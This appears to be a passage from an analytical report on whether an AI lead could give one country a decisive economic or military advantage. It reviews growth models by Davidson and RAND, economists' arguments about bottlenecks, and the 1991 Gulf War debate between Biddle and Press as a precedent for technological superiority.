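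The US government has strong powers to deny AI to others, but in June 2026 it could not keep foreigners from using a Chinese model. On 12 June it banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company switched the model off for everyone. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. By then, they had helped to increase worldwide demand for a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, some experts told Geo News in *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

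The US government might take control of the companies in a crisis, and it could easily seize their data centres in the United States. Making more chips would be harder. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC uses machines from ASML in the Netherlands to make most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. The 7 to 1 lead in computing capacity would be difficult to renew without both TSMC and ASML.

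## Could AI give one country an unprecedented economic lead?

China's AI models are roughly six months behind American ones. How large an economic gap a lag produces depends on how fast the leading economy is growing. Suppose two countries of equal potential follow the same path of growth, one of them *D* years behind the other. If output grows at a yearly rate *g*, then

leader's output ÷ follower's output = (1 + *g*)ᴰ

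At 3 per cent annual growth, a two-year lag leaves the leader's economy 6 per cent larger than its rival's. At 30 per cent growth, the same lag leaves it 69 per cent larger. For a two-year lag to produce a hundredfold lead, the leading economy would have to grow tenfold every year.

| Growth of the leading economy, per year | Follower six months behind | Two years behind | Ten years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
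| 3% | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| 13% | 1.06 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 100% (doubling) | 1.4 | 4 | 1,024 |

The lag in this formula is that of the whole economy, which may be much longer than the lag in AI models. A company can copy a model in months, but the factories and power stations that turn it into output take longer to build. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 15 months to 5.5 years for a data centre.

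### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that growth might keep accelerating after AGI, which he assumes can do physical as well as cognitive work. A country could then spend part of its output on more AI systems and robots, whose work would raise output further. Until now, a country that kept buying machines eventually ran short of people to work with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that this limit would disappear if AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled workers.

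In Davidson's simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Its output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. For example, let *k* be 0.05, and let the leader start with an output of 1 and the follower with 0.5.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
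|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 16 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 21 | 100% | 4.8% |

The follower in this example is on the same path as the leader and stays exactly 20 years behind, but those 20 years contain more and more growth. Davidson gives a similar example, in which a country with an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If both economies eventually double every two years and the rival is still 14 years behind, the leader is seven doublings ahead, which makes its economy 128 times as large.

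In year 20 the formula divides by zero, and the leader's output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the formula must stop holding before then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites a well-known cautionary example. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past well but was a poor forecast, because population growth began to slow within about a decade.

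Economists have derived runaway growth from other assumptions too. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a growing economy produces more data, which lets machines take over more tasks, and output again becomes infinite in a finite time. Such models show that runaway growth is a coherent idea, but they can't show how long a real economy would grow this way before something else ran short.

### Why the larger economy might not win

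Davidson then considers four objections to his argument. The simplest is that the other countries could trade with each other and grow as a bloc. The leader would then need more than half of world output, but the United States produces only about a quarter at market exchange rates. Davidson doubts that the United States could negotiate a larger share, because a country that would become insignificant on its own has little leverage.

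He thinks the United States might instead pass half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 70 per cent of the total. But the comparison is generous, because it covers four centuries. Between 1700 and 1870, when Britain industrialised, its share only tripled on Maddison's figures. Tripling the American ratio gives 3:3, or half of world output. At purchasing power parity, the American share is now nearer 15 per cent, and tripling the ratio would raise it to about 35 per cent, the same as in 1945.

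An alliance could pass the threshold sooner. Davidson's rounded shares are 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. They add up to 50.5 per cent, so the alliance would fall below half if any member stayed out.

Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a United States that already has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading. If every country's output fell to a third, the American share would not change, and the United States could still outgrow the others. The loss might also be brief if economies were doubling every year or faster. But the leader could lose more than the others. If it had 60 per cent of world output and lost two-thirds of it because it could no longer buy chipmaking machines, while the others lost only one-third, it would be left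 with 20 per cent of the original world output and the others with about 27 per cent. Its share would then fall to 43 per cent. Davidson thinks gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden break, and it would give the leader time to replace its suppliers and the others time to prepare.

He finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can learn from a product they buy, and American companies would have strong reasons to sell to them. AI could supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots and could use them to build more. If several American companies competed for the contract, much of the profit might also stay in Germany.

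To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer, accepting a smaller world economy in order to hold a larger share of it. Davidson doubts that a democracy would do this to other democracies, though he can imagine it after a coup by a small group whose AI systems ran the government and the economy. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their current export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

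His last objection is that the winning bloc could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone invited to join the 51 should worry about being left out of the 26. A common ideology might hold such a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He deliberately does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent this. His threshold of half of world output is well above the 35 to 37 per cent that the United States had in 1945, so a country that met it would already have a record share before it began to outgrow the rest of the world.

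### Energy from space

A country could also enlarge its lead by taking resources in space that nobody uses yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an overwhelming advantage. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take 90 per cent of these resources or only about 60 per cent. If each country took a share in proportion to its economy, expansion into space would not widen the gap.

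A temporary lead could still make the gap permanent. If technology reaches its limits, the leader will stop growing and the others will catch up, unless the leader has used its advantage to occupy the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory there, but it might not restrain a country that far ahead. However, this argument assumes that a country already has a lead and can build industry in space on a scale that nobody has come close to.

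### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma's model does not require the leader to start with half of the world's output. It contains two economies, a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them:

- **technology**, meaning how much a given amount of human or AI labour can produce
- **deployment**, meaning how widely the economy uses AI
- **hardware**, such as chips, data centres and energy
- **capital**, meaning other machines and buildings

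The model measures each gap in logarithms, so that 0 is equality, 0.7 is a lead of 2 to 1 and 4.6 is a lead of 100 to 1. The leader enjoys a head start for 3 to 24 months, which then fades. After that, the gaps change as follows:

- yearly change in technology gap = *λ*ₓ × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap
- yearly change in deployment gap = *ρ* × technology gap + *λ*_z × deployment gap, minus a penalty if deployment outruns hardware
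- yearly change in hardware gap = *μ* × income gap + *λ*ₕ × hardware gap

The most important number is *λ*ₓ. If it is negative, copying closes the technology gap over time; at −0.14, half of the gap disappears in about five years. If it is positive, the gap keeps widening because the leader uses its better AI to improve AI faster than the follower can. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

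A lead can also become permanent without one. Companies that use AI widely learn from experience, which improves the technology (*β*), and better technology encourages wider use (*ρ*). The gap grows if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *λ*ₓ × *λ*_z. If both *λ*s are −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone, and the product of the *λ*s is 0.04. If *β* is 0.3 and *ρ* is 0.2, their product is 0.06, so the lead grows even though the follower keeps copying. If *β* is only 0.1 and *ρ* is still 0.2, their product is 0.02 and the lead disappears.

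Hardware shortages slow this process, but they can also protect the leader. A richer country can afford more chips and data centres, so it can use more AI and become richer still. A follower that lacks hardware has less income to buy more.

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The results after 20 years were:

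| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gap tends to close | 844 | 21% |
| The gap tends to grow but has not reached 100 to 1 | 1,132 | 28% |
| The income gap has reached 100 to 1 | 2,024 | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years. So a lead can be "decisive" in Sytsma's sense, because it reinforces itself, and still be smaller than many ordinary gaps between countries. A longer head start mostly made the gap widen faster in the runs where it widened. When investment responded quickly, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and in 62 per cent with a two-year head start. The share of runs in which the gap closed stayed at about a fifth.

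### What produces the hundredfold gaps?

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 per cent, had a positive *λ*ₓ, which means that a technology gap causes further widening. Sytsma drew *λ*ₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed this effect from the start.

| Assumption about the technology gap | Approximate runs | Reached 100 to 1 | Rate |
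|---|---|---|---|
| It feeds on itself | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Copying closes it | 1,500 | 82 | 5.5%, or one in 18 |

The 51 per cent figure depends mainly on where Sytsma placed the ends of the range, so it is not an estimate of how likely a hundredfold gap is, and he does not present it as one. If the chance of a self-reinforcing technology gap were set at 10 per cent and the rest of the model left unchanged, about 13 per cent of runs would produce a hundredfold gap.

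The lower end of the range has some historical support, from studies of how quickly technical knowledge loses its value. There is no precedent for the upper end, so Sytsma built it from several assumptions. AI software now improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after copying. This gives

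0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which he rounds down to 0.5. The quarter is simply an assumption. If only a tenth of the speed-up lasted, the ceiling would be about 0.2.

Another problem is that the calculation gives a difference in growth rates, but the model multiplies it by the size of the gap, so the growth difference keeps increasing. With a starting technology lead of 1.65 to 1, a constant growth difference of 0.5 would produce a lead of 20 to 1 after five years. If the 0.5 is instead multiplied by the gap, the lead exceeds 400 to 1. The highest values of *λ*ₓ therefore assume a considerably stronger effect than the evidence supports.

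*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews a quantity that bears on whether a technology gap could feed on itself. This quantity, *r*, measures whether better AI adds research labour faster than further progress gets harder. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Ho and Whitfill estimate values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research, once AI does all the work. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else ran short, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But AI does not yet do all the work, and according to the paper, the gains so far fall short of the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and co-authors, leaves estimating the threshold for a model that includes the wider economy to future research.

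A value of *r* above 1 would not by itself make *λ*ₓ positive. *r* describes whether AI speeds up its own progress, while *λ*ₓ describes whether the leader pulls away from a follower who can copy. If China stayed six months behind while progress became ten times as fast, it would be behind by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace. The technology gap would be much larger, but it would stop growing once the pace stopped increasing.

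Other simplifications favour divergence. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. He also derives a version without full replacement, in which a self-reinforcing lead remains possible, but he does not simulate it. The model has no explicit trade between the two economies and no other countries for the follower to ally with, so it leaves out Davidson's objection about trading blocs. It also holds the strength of copying constant as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges that if a wider gap made copying more rewarding, divergence could end in a large but limited gap.

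### Could a follower stop the process?

Sytsma also tests policies that the follower adopts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its building of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have developed.

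| Policy and type of gap | Weak version | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, technology gap feeds on itself | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial, it does not | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, technology gap feeds on itself | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, it does not | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Denial fails against a self-reinforcing technology gap largely because its modeled effect is so small. The medium version lowers *λ*ₓ by 0.04 and the strong version by 0.06, while *λ*ₓ can be as high as 0.5, so denial could seldom turn a positive *λ*ₓ negative. The better results in the second row come from only about 80 runs.

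Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with a self-reinforcing technology gap, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early. It fits the other runs less well, since strengthening the policy without changing when it began raised the success rate from 30 to 93 per cent.

A country with a fifth of the leader's income probably also couldn't deny the leader anything unless it controlled something the leader could not replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. Today, the country that leads in AI is the one using export controls against the country behind it.

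### Why many economists expect slower growth

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites several forecasts of growth, which differ enormously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that growth of 30 per cent a year or more is possible by the end of the decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1.25 per cent to output over ten years, or 0.12 per cent a year. According to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*, the White House report on the Great Divergence predicts that AI will widen the gaps between countries, mainly to America's benefit, but stresses that the outcome is uncertain.

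*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most developed argument for slow growth. It finds that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so automation helps mostly by moving work from people to machines. But many tasks depend on one another, and the slowest limits the rest. A drug company that designs a thousand medicines in a day still has to test them on patients. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

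If AI takes over a share *s* of all working hours and people move to the remaining jobs, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), however good the AI becomes. The same arithmetic applies to researchers whose AI writes only their code.

| Share of working hours AI takes over | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 83% | 6 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Suppose two countries start with equal economies and only one gains from AI. For the leader's economy to become six times as large as the follower's, AI would have to do five-sixths of all the work in it. In this sense, Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

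Such links are most likely to remain in physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named partly for the observation that walking or handling objects is often harder for machines than algebra. It calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the economy either does unlimited amounts of that work or values it ever more highly. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated, people will still have work to do, however much computing power there is.

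Tasks left to people can hold up AI research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that for acceleration to last, AI must also need less computing power to run. Otherwise, a given stock of chips can run only a fixed number of automated researchers, while discoveries get harder to make.

Those who expect faster growth mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but think AI will remove them sooner. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30 per cent because it thinks automation will come earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AI could direct human workers before robots were ready to replace them, and that whoever automated manual labour would become immensely rich. The prospect of such wealth is a good reason to expect companies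 to try, but they may not succeed within a decade, the period over which the economists' argument is most persuasive.

Slow adoption is a weaker reason to expect a small gap between countries. If every country adopts AI slowly, growth and the gap are both modest. But if only the follower is slow, it falls further behind, and the gap can be large even without explosive growth. At 13 per cent growth, a follower ten years behind faces a lead of 3.4 to 1, while at 30 per cent growth, a follower two years behind faces a lead of only 1.7 to 1.

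### How the outcomes compare with earlier leads

Most of the scenarios in the table start from equal economies. Davidson's example starts from a lead of 2 to 1, and Sytsma's figures are for income per head.

| Scenario | Leader ÷ follower | Comparison with earlier leads |
|---|---|---|
| Output 4% higher by 2040, leader alone gains | 1.04 | Negligible |
| Sytsma, average of the slowly growing gaps | 1.3 | Smaller than the American lead around 2000 (2.3) |
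| 30% growth, two years behind | 1.7 | Smaller than the American lead around 2000 |
| 13% growth, ten years behind | 3.4 | Near the leader's median advantage over great powers, 1820–1990 (3.7) |
| Davidson's equation, year 16 of the example | 6 | Equal to Qing China's lead in 1820 |
| 30% growth, ten years behind | 14 | Larger than any earlier peak |
| Davidson's equation, year 19 of the example | 21 | Larger than any earlier peak |
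| Sytsma, hundredfold gap | 100 | Far beyond any gap between great powers |

China's economy is 1.3 times the size of America's at purchasing power parity, so a two-year American lead at 30 per cent growth would put the United States ahead by only 1.3 to 1. At market exchange rates, America's economy is already about one and a half times the size of China's, and the same lead would widen the ratio to 2.6 to 1. If American income per head were a hundred times China's, the gap in total output would be smaller because China has more people. With today's populations, the American economy would be about 24 times the size of China's, still four times Qing China's record.

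If two economies started out equal, a leader two years ahead would have to grow by about 145 per cent a year to become more than six times as large as its rival. A leader ten years ahead would need growth of only 20 per cent. That is much easier to imagine, but it would produce a record lead only if China took ten years to adopt what American factories already used, and China installs far more industrial robots than the United States.

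## What did the 1991 Gulf War show about fighting with a technological lead?

A country might gain a large military lead from AI before its economy pulled far ahead. Some writers on AI cite as a precedent the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few of its own people. Scholars disagree about how much of the coalition's success was due to its technology.

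### The war and the forecasts

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A US-led coalition then spent more than five months gathering forces, mostly in Saudi Arabia, and Iraq did little to stop it. *The Victor*, a US Air Force history (Jamieson 2015), dates the war from 17 January to 28 February 1991. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in a four-day ground campaign.

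*Victory Misunderstood* (1996), by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, describes the ground fighting in detail. The Coalition had 795,000 troops. Iraq had 26 divisions of conscript infantry along the border, nine better mechanised divisions behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, its elite force, in the rear. During the war, American commanders thought these units had 547,000 men, but a later survey for the US Air Force estimated 200,000 to 220,000 on the eve of the ground attack.

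US Marines attacked near the coast while two army corps swung around the western end of the Iraqi line. Most of the conscripts surrendered quickly, but much of the Republican Guard fought. The American corps that attacked the Guard destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

About 240 Coalition troops died, or one in 3,300. Israel's loss rate in its one-sided victory of 1967 was more than ten times as high. Forecasts collected by the Dupuy Institute in *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) and by the Los Angeles Times (1991) show that hardly anyone had expected Coalition losses to be so low.

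| Forecaster | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Barry Posen, who later wrote *Command of the Commons* | 4,000 casualties, including 1,000 dead, or 10,000 casualties at worst |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | At least 1,049 American dead in the best case |
| Edward Luttwak, defence consultant | "Thousands" of dead |
| Center for Defense Information | At least 10,000 dead in a 12-week advance to Baghdad |
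| **Actual result** | About 240 Coalition dead, including 147 Americans killed in combat |

The fourth forecast assumed an advance to Baghdad, which the Coalition never made. The others were too high partly because forecasters reasoned from earlier wars. Posen took his casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and from the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The military historian Trevor Dupuy, whose forecast was also too high, said afterwards that he had underestimated the bombing, the surprise and the Coalition's superiority in combat. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) adds that he had assumed an Iraqi force of 480,000, more than twice the later estimate. The US Army's own planners made similar errors, according to Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*. A government that thinks AI has given it a decisive lead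 would have the same difficulty forecasting casualties, and could as easily underestimate them.

### The "revolution in military affairs"

Many American strategists concluded that warfare had changed fundamentally. *War in the Information Age* (Mahnken, 1995) predicted that computing would bring about a revolution in military affairs within a few decades, meaning a change in weapons and in how armed forces organise and fight with them, large enough to make older forces obsolete. Armies would use information and long-range precision weapons to paralyse an enemy instead of wearing it down.

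Advocates of this view wanted the United States to move money from tanks, carriers and ordinary aircraft to precision weapons and information systems, and some were willing to cut training to pay for this. According to *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, the air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo later in the 1990s strengthened the belief that the United States could achieve its goals largely from the air, although local ground forces were also fighting in both places.

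But Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia* notes that advocates disagreed about whether 1991 began a new kind of war or was the culmination of decades of work. The second reading is a better guide to AI. American aircraft had dropped laser-guided bombs on North Vietnam in 1972, so the Coalition's members had had almost twenty years to practise the methods they used.

### Technology, morale or skill?

The most common explanation for the low losses is technology, especially in the air. Stealth aircraft and radar-hunting missiles opened Iraqi airspace, sensors found targets, and guided bombs destroyed them. The bombing destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks in the area and nearly 60 per cent of its artillery. But about 2,000 tanks survived, and the Republican Guard lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks.

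*The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (Press, 2001) concludes that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory, and gives more credit to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops. Press argues that the bombing did not critically reduce Iraq's forces, cut their supplies, break their morale, or stop them from moving or communicating. A blog post summarising his argument, *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), finds his evidence inconclusive.

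Another explanation is that the Iraqis barely fought. In *The Perfect Enemy*, John Mueller complains that well-known accounts of the victory hardly mention Iraqi morale. Epstein defended his forecast on similar grounds, telling the Los Angeles Times that "the Iraqis didn't resist". This explains the surrenders at the border well, but not the later battles. Biddle shows that Republican Guard units moved into new positions two days before the Americans reached them, returned fire at close range, and in one case counterattacked after losing their line. By his lowest estimate, 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles resisted, more tanks than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

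Biddle thinks the losses were so low because new technology let a skilled attacker punish mistakes far more severely than before. Iraqi troops piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a tank shell, and on a flat desert they showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi scouts also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming. Bombing made this mistake much worse. Crews had learned that aircraft targeted tanks, so they sheltered in bunkers, and many ran there again when American tanks opened fire. In one part of the battlefield, 18 minutes passed before any Iraqi fired back.

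### Re-running the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle tested his explanation on the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February, three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles came upon a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost two of their own, one to Iraqi fire and one to friendly fire.

Researchers afterwards surveyed the battlefield, interviewed participants and reconstructed the movements of individual vehicles. Biddle used simulations of the battle in Janus, a US Army computer model that represents each weapon separately. The simulations varied two Iraqi mistakes, two American technologies and one possible American mistake. The technologies were thermal sights, which detect heat through dust and darkness, and control of the air, represented by its effect on Iraqi crews.

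| What changed from the real battle | Iraqi mistakes that remained | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Iraqis had good positions | No warning | 5 |
| Iraqis had warning | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Iraqis had good positions and warning | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights, and Iraqis had warning | Poor positions | 39 |
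| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Americans arrived strung out | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

The effect of each factor depended on the others. When the Americans kept all their technology, correcting one Iraqi mistake made almost no difference to American losses, but correcting both increased them by about 48 vehicles. Without thermal sights, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles if the Iraqis made both mistakes and 37 more if they made only one. This is partly because a thermal sight can't detect a tank hidden below ground level, so the attackers have to come close enough for the defenders to see them too.

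The most alarming result, the loss of almost 50 American vehicles, came from a run that pitted the Americans against excellent crews in Soviet tanks. Janus gives every crew American-quality skills unless the user adds mistakes, so the run did not show how the actual Iraqi crews would have done in better dug-in positions. When the US Army ran the model with tanks only partly dug in, American losses were much closer to those in runs that left in one Iraqi mistake. Biddle's own runs thus suggest that a technological lead would look decisive against most armies, because few avoid nearly all mistakes.

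He also has evidence from outside the model. Most of the Marines' tanks were 1960s models without thermal sights, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, units with modern tanks almost always lost mock battles to a resident force that imitated Soviet equipment. That force was highly skilled, though it also had the advantage of fighting repeatedly on the same ground.

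### The replies to Biddle

Press argued in 1997 that either better technology or better skill would have been enough. His evidence for skill was a battle at the Burqan oil field, where lightly equipped Marines defeated an Iraqi attack without loss. His evidence for technology was the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks firing at close range could not pierce the front armour of American M1 tanks.

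Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replies that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which normally brings far fewer losses than attacking a prepared position. He calculates that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi al-Batin together scored between four and 11 hits. Four of those hits destroyed M1s from the side or rear, and better gunners would have destroyed more.

Biddle also says that he and Press are explaining different results, which seems right. Biddle is explaining why the Coalition's loss rate was a tenth of Israel's in 1967, and Press why the Coalition won so easily. At the Israeli rate, the Coalition would have lost about 2,400 people or more and still won a crushing victory. So Press may be right that the Coalition would have won with less technology, while Biddle is right that it would have lost more people. For a government deciding whether to start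 a war, the losses may matter as much as the outcome.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle relied too heavily on a simulation of one short battle and neglected air power. They thought the Coalition won because it understood what was happening on the battlefield and the Iraqis did not, having been "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" by bombing. Biddle replied that the simulation took up about eight of his article's 40 pages. He also argued that, despite the bombing, the Iraqis moved about five divisions into the Americans' path after the ground attack began, and that they had fought badly against Iran in the 1980s too, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

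Biddle makes the stronger case in this exchange about Iraqi skill, but the simulation is a weak test of air power. It left out most of what five weeks of bombing did, such as destroying command posts and discouraging large movements. His conclusion that skill and technology multiply each other's effects is well supported, but it is uncertain how much of technology's effect came from air power.

### What the victory achieved, and later wars

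The war freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The Los Angeles Times reported that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the Coalition commander, told Congress in June 1991 that he had expected Iraqis to overthrow Saddam soon after the war but no longer did. Iraq then obstructed the United Nations inspectors sent to destroy its most dangerous weapons. Like Britain in the First Opium War, the Coalition had a limited aim that force could achieve directly, but its other hopes depended on what Iraqis did afterwards.

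In 2003 a much smaller force invaded Iraq and defeated its army again. American and British troops took Baghdad in three weeks, and about 170 of them had died by 1 May. The Dupuy Institute counts both wars as cases where the better-quality force inflicted casualties at a higher rate. But the second war is weak evidence about technology, because sanctions had prevented Iraq from rebuilding its army. The insurgency that followed the invasion killed far more of the occupying troops than the invasion itself had.

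The war in Ukraine has gone very differently. Russia had many more aircraft, tanks and missiles in February 2022 but failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences or take Kyiv. Both sides then acquired drones and precision weapons in large numbers. When Ukraine attacked in the summer of 2023 with Western tanks, minefields slowed its columns while Russian drones and helicopters destroyed vehicles. The war shows that precision weapons bring no quick victories once both armies have them, but it doesn't show that a lead like the Coalition's would fail, because neither side had one.

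Countermeasures can also appear within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that American satellite-guided Excalibur shells had reportedly hit their targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after the Russians learned to jam them, the figure was 6 per cent.

### From the Gulf War to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the Gulf War to argue that a short lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, would be decisive. He thinks the Coalition won because its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might give as great an advantage as the Coalition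 had. If AI improved very rapidly, a lead of months might be enough. He applies this argument even to opponents with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have.

If military technology advances ten times as fast as before, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. A six-month lead, roughly what American AI models have over Chinese ones, equals only five years. Progress would have to be 40 times as fast for six months to equal 20 years.

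It is less clear that the gap in 1991 was 20 to 30 years. Iraq's best tank, the T-72, entered service in the early 1970s and the American M1A1 in the mid-1980s, but the Marines' M60s were an older design than the T-72. Aschenbrenner also writes that the Coalition at best barely matched Iraq in numbers, when attacking a dug-in enemy normally requires an advantage of 3 or 5 to 1. By the later estimates of Iraqi strength, the Coalition had nearly four times as many troops. His claim holds up better locally, since the Americans at 73 Easting attacked a larger force. Biddle suspects that the result would have been similar if Iraq had had American equipment and used it as badly as it used its own. If he is right, the war is poor evidence of what a gap in technology does by itself.

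### How fast could AI become fielded weapons?

A design is of no military use until someone has tested it, built it in quantity and trained people to use it. Suppose an advanced fighter takes 16 years, which is within Brooks and Wohlforth's range, with six years for design, six for testing and four for production and training. If AI makes only the design stage ten times as fast, the total falls to 10.6 years. If each generation of aircraft builds on the last, progress is about 1.5 times as fast, and a three-year lead equals four and a half years of ordinary progress, instead of the 30 it would equal if every stage were ten times as fast.

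AI would have to speed up every stage about tenfold to make the whole process ten times faster. Simulation could replace some testing, but the jamming of the Excalibur shells is the kind of problem that armies tend to discover in combat. AI has a much better chance of speeding up work on small drones and software. Both armies in Ukraine have changed theirs within weeks or months, and a country could put better software into weapons it already owned. An AI lead would probably improve drones and software long before it produced a new fighter or submarine.

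### Would the opponent adapt?

Iraq gave its enemies months to prepare and then fought badly. China has studied that war for three decades and built many of its missiles to hit the bases and ships that American forces would need. Aschenbrenner's more recent example, the interception of about 99 per cent of the roughly 300 drones and missiles that Iran fired at Israel in April 2024, is also a poor guide to how a more capable attack would fare. Iran attacked again that October with ballistic missiles alone, and about 30 of them hit a single air base, according to analysts who studied satellite images.

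If the damage superior technology does depends on skill, AI could help the weaker side adapt. A government with a model six months out of date could still use it to plan defences, check that units had dug in properly and coordinate artillery. That would remove some of the mistakes that made 1991 so one-sided.

But better technology also raises the standard defenders have to meet. In Biddle's simulations, the more advanced the attacker's equipment, the fewer mistakes the defenders could safely make. A tank below ground level was safe from a thermal sight in 1991, but a cheap drone could fly over the pit and see it. Biddle allows that future weapons might overturn his conclusions. Superintelligence could well do so if it found ways around every known form of concealment.

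### Could factories build enough?

Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, most of them small. A country starting at that level would have to double its output nine times to make a billion a year. That would take nine years if output doubled annually, or three years if it doubled every four months.

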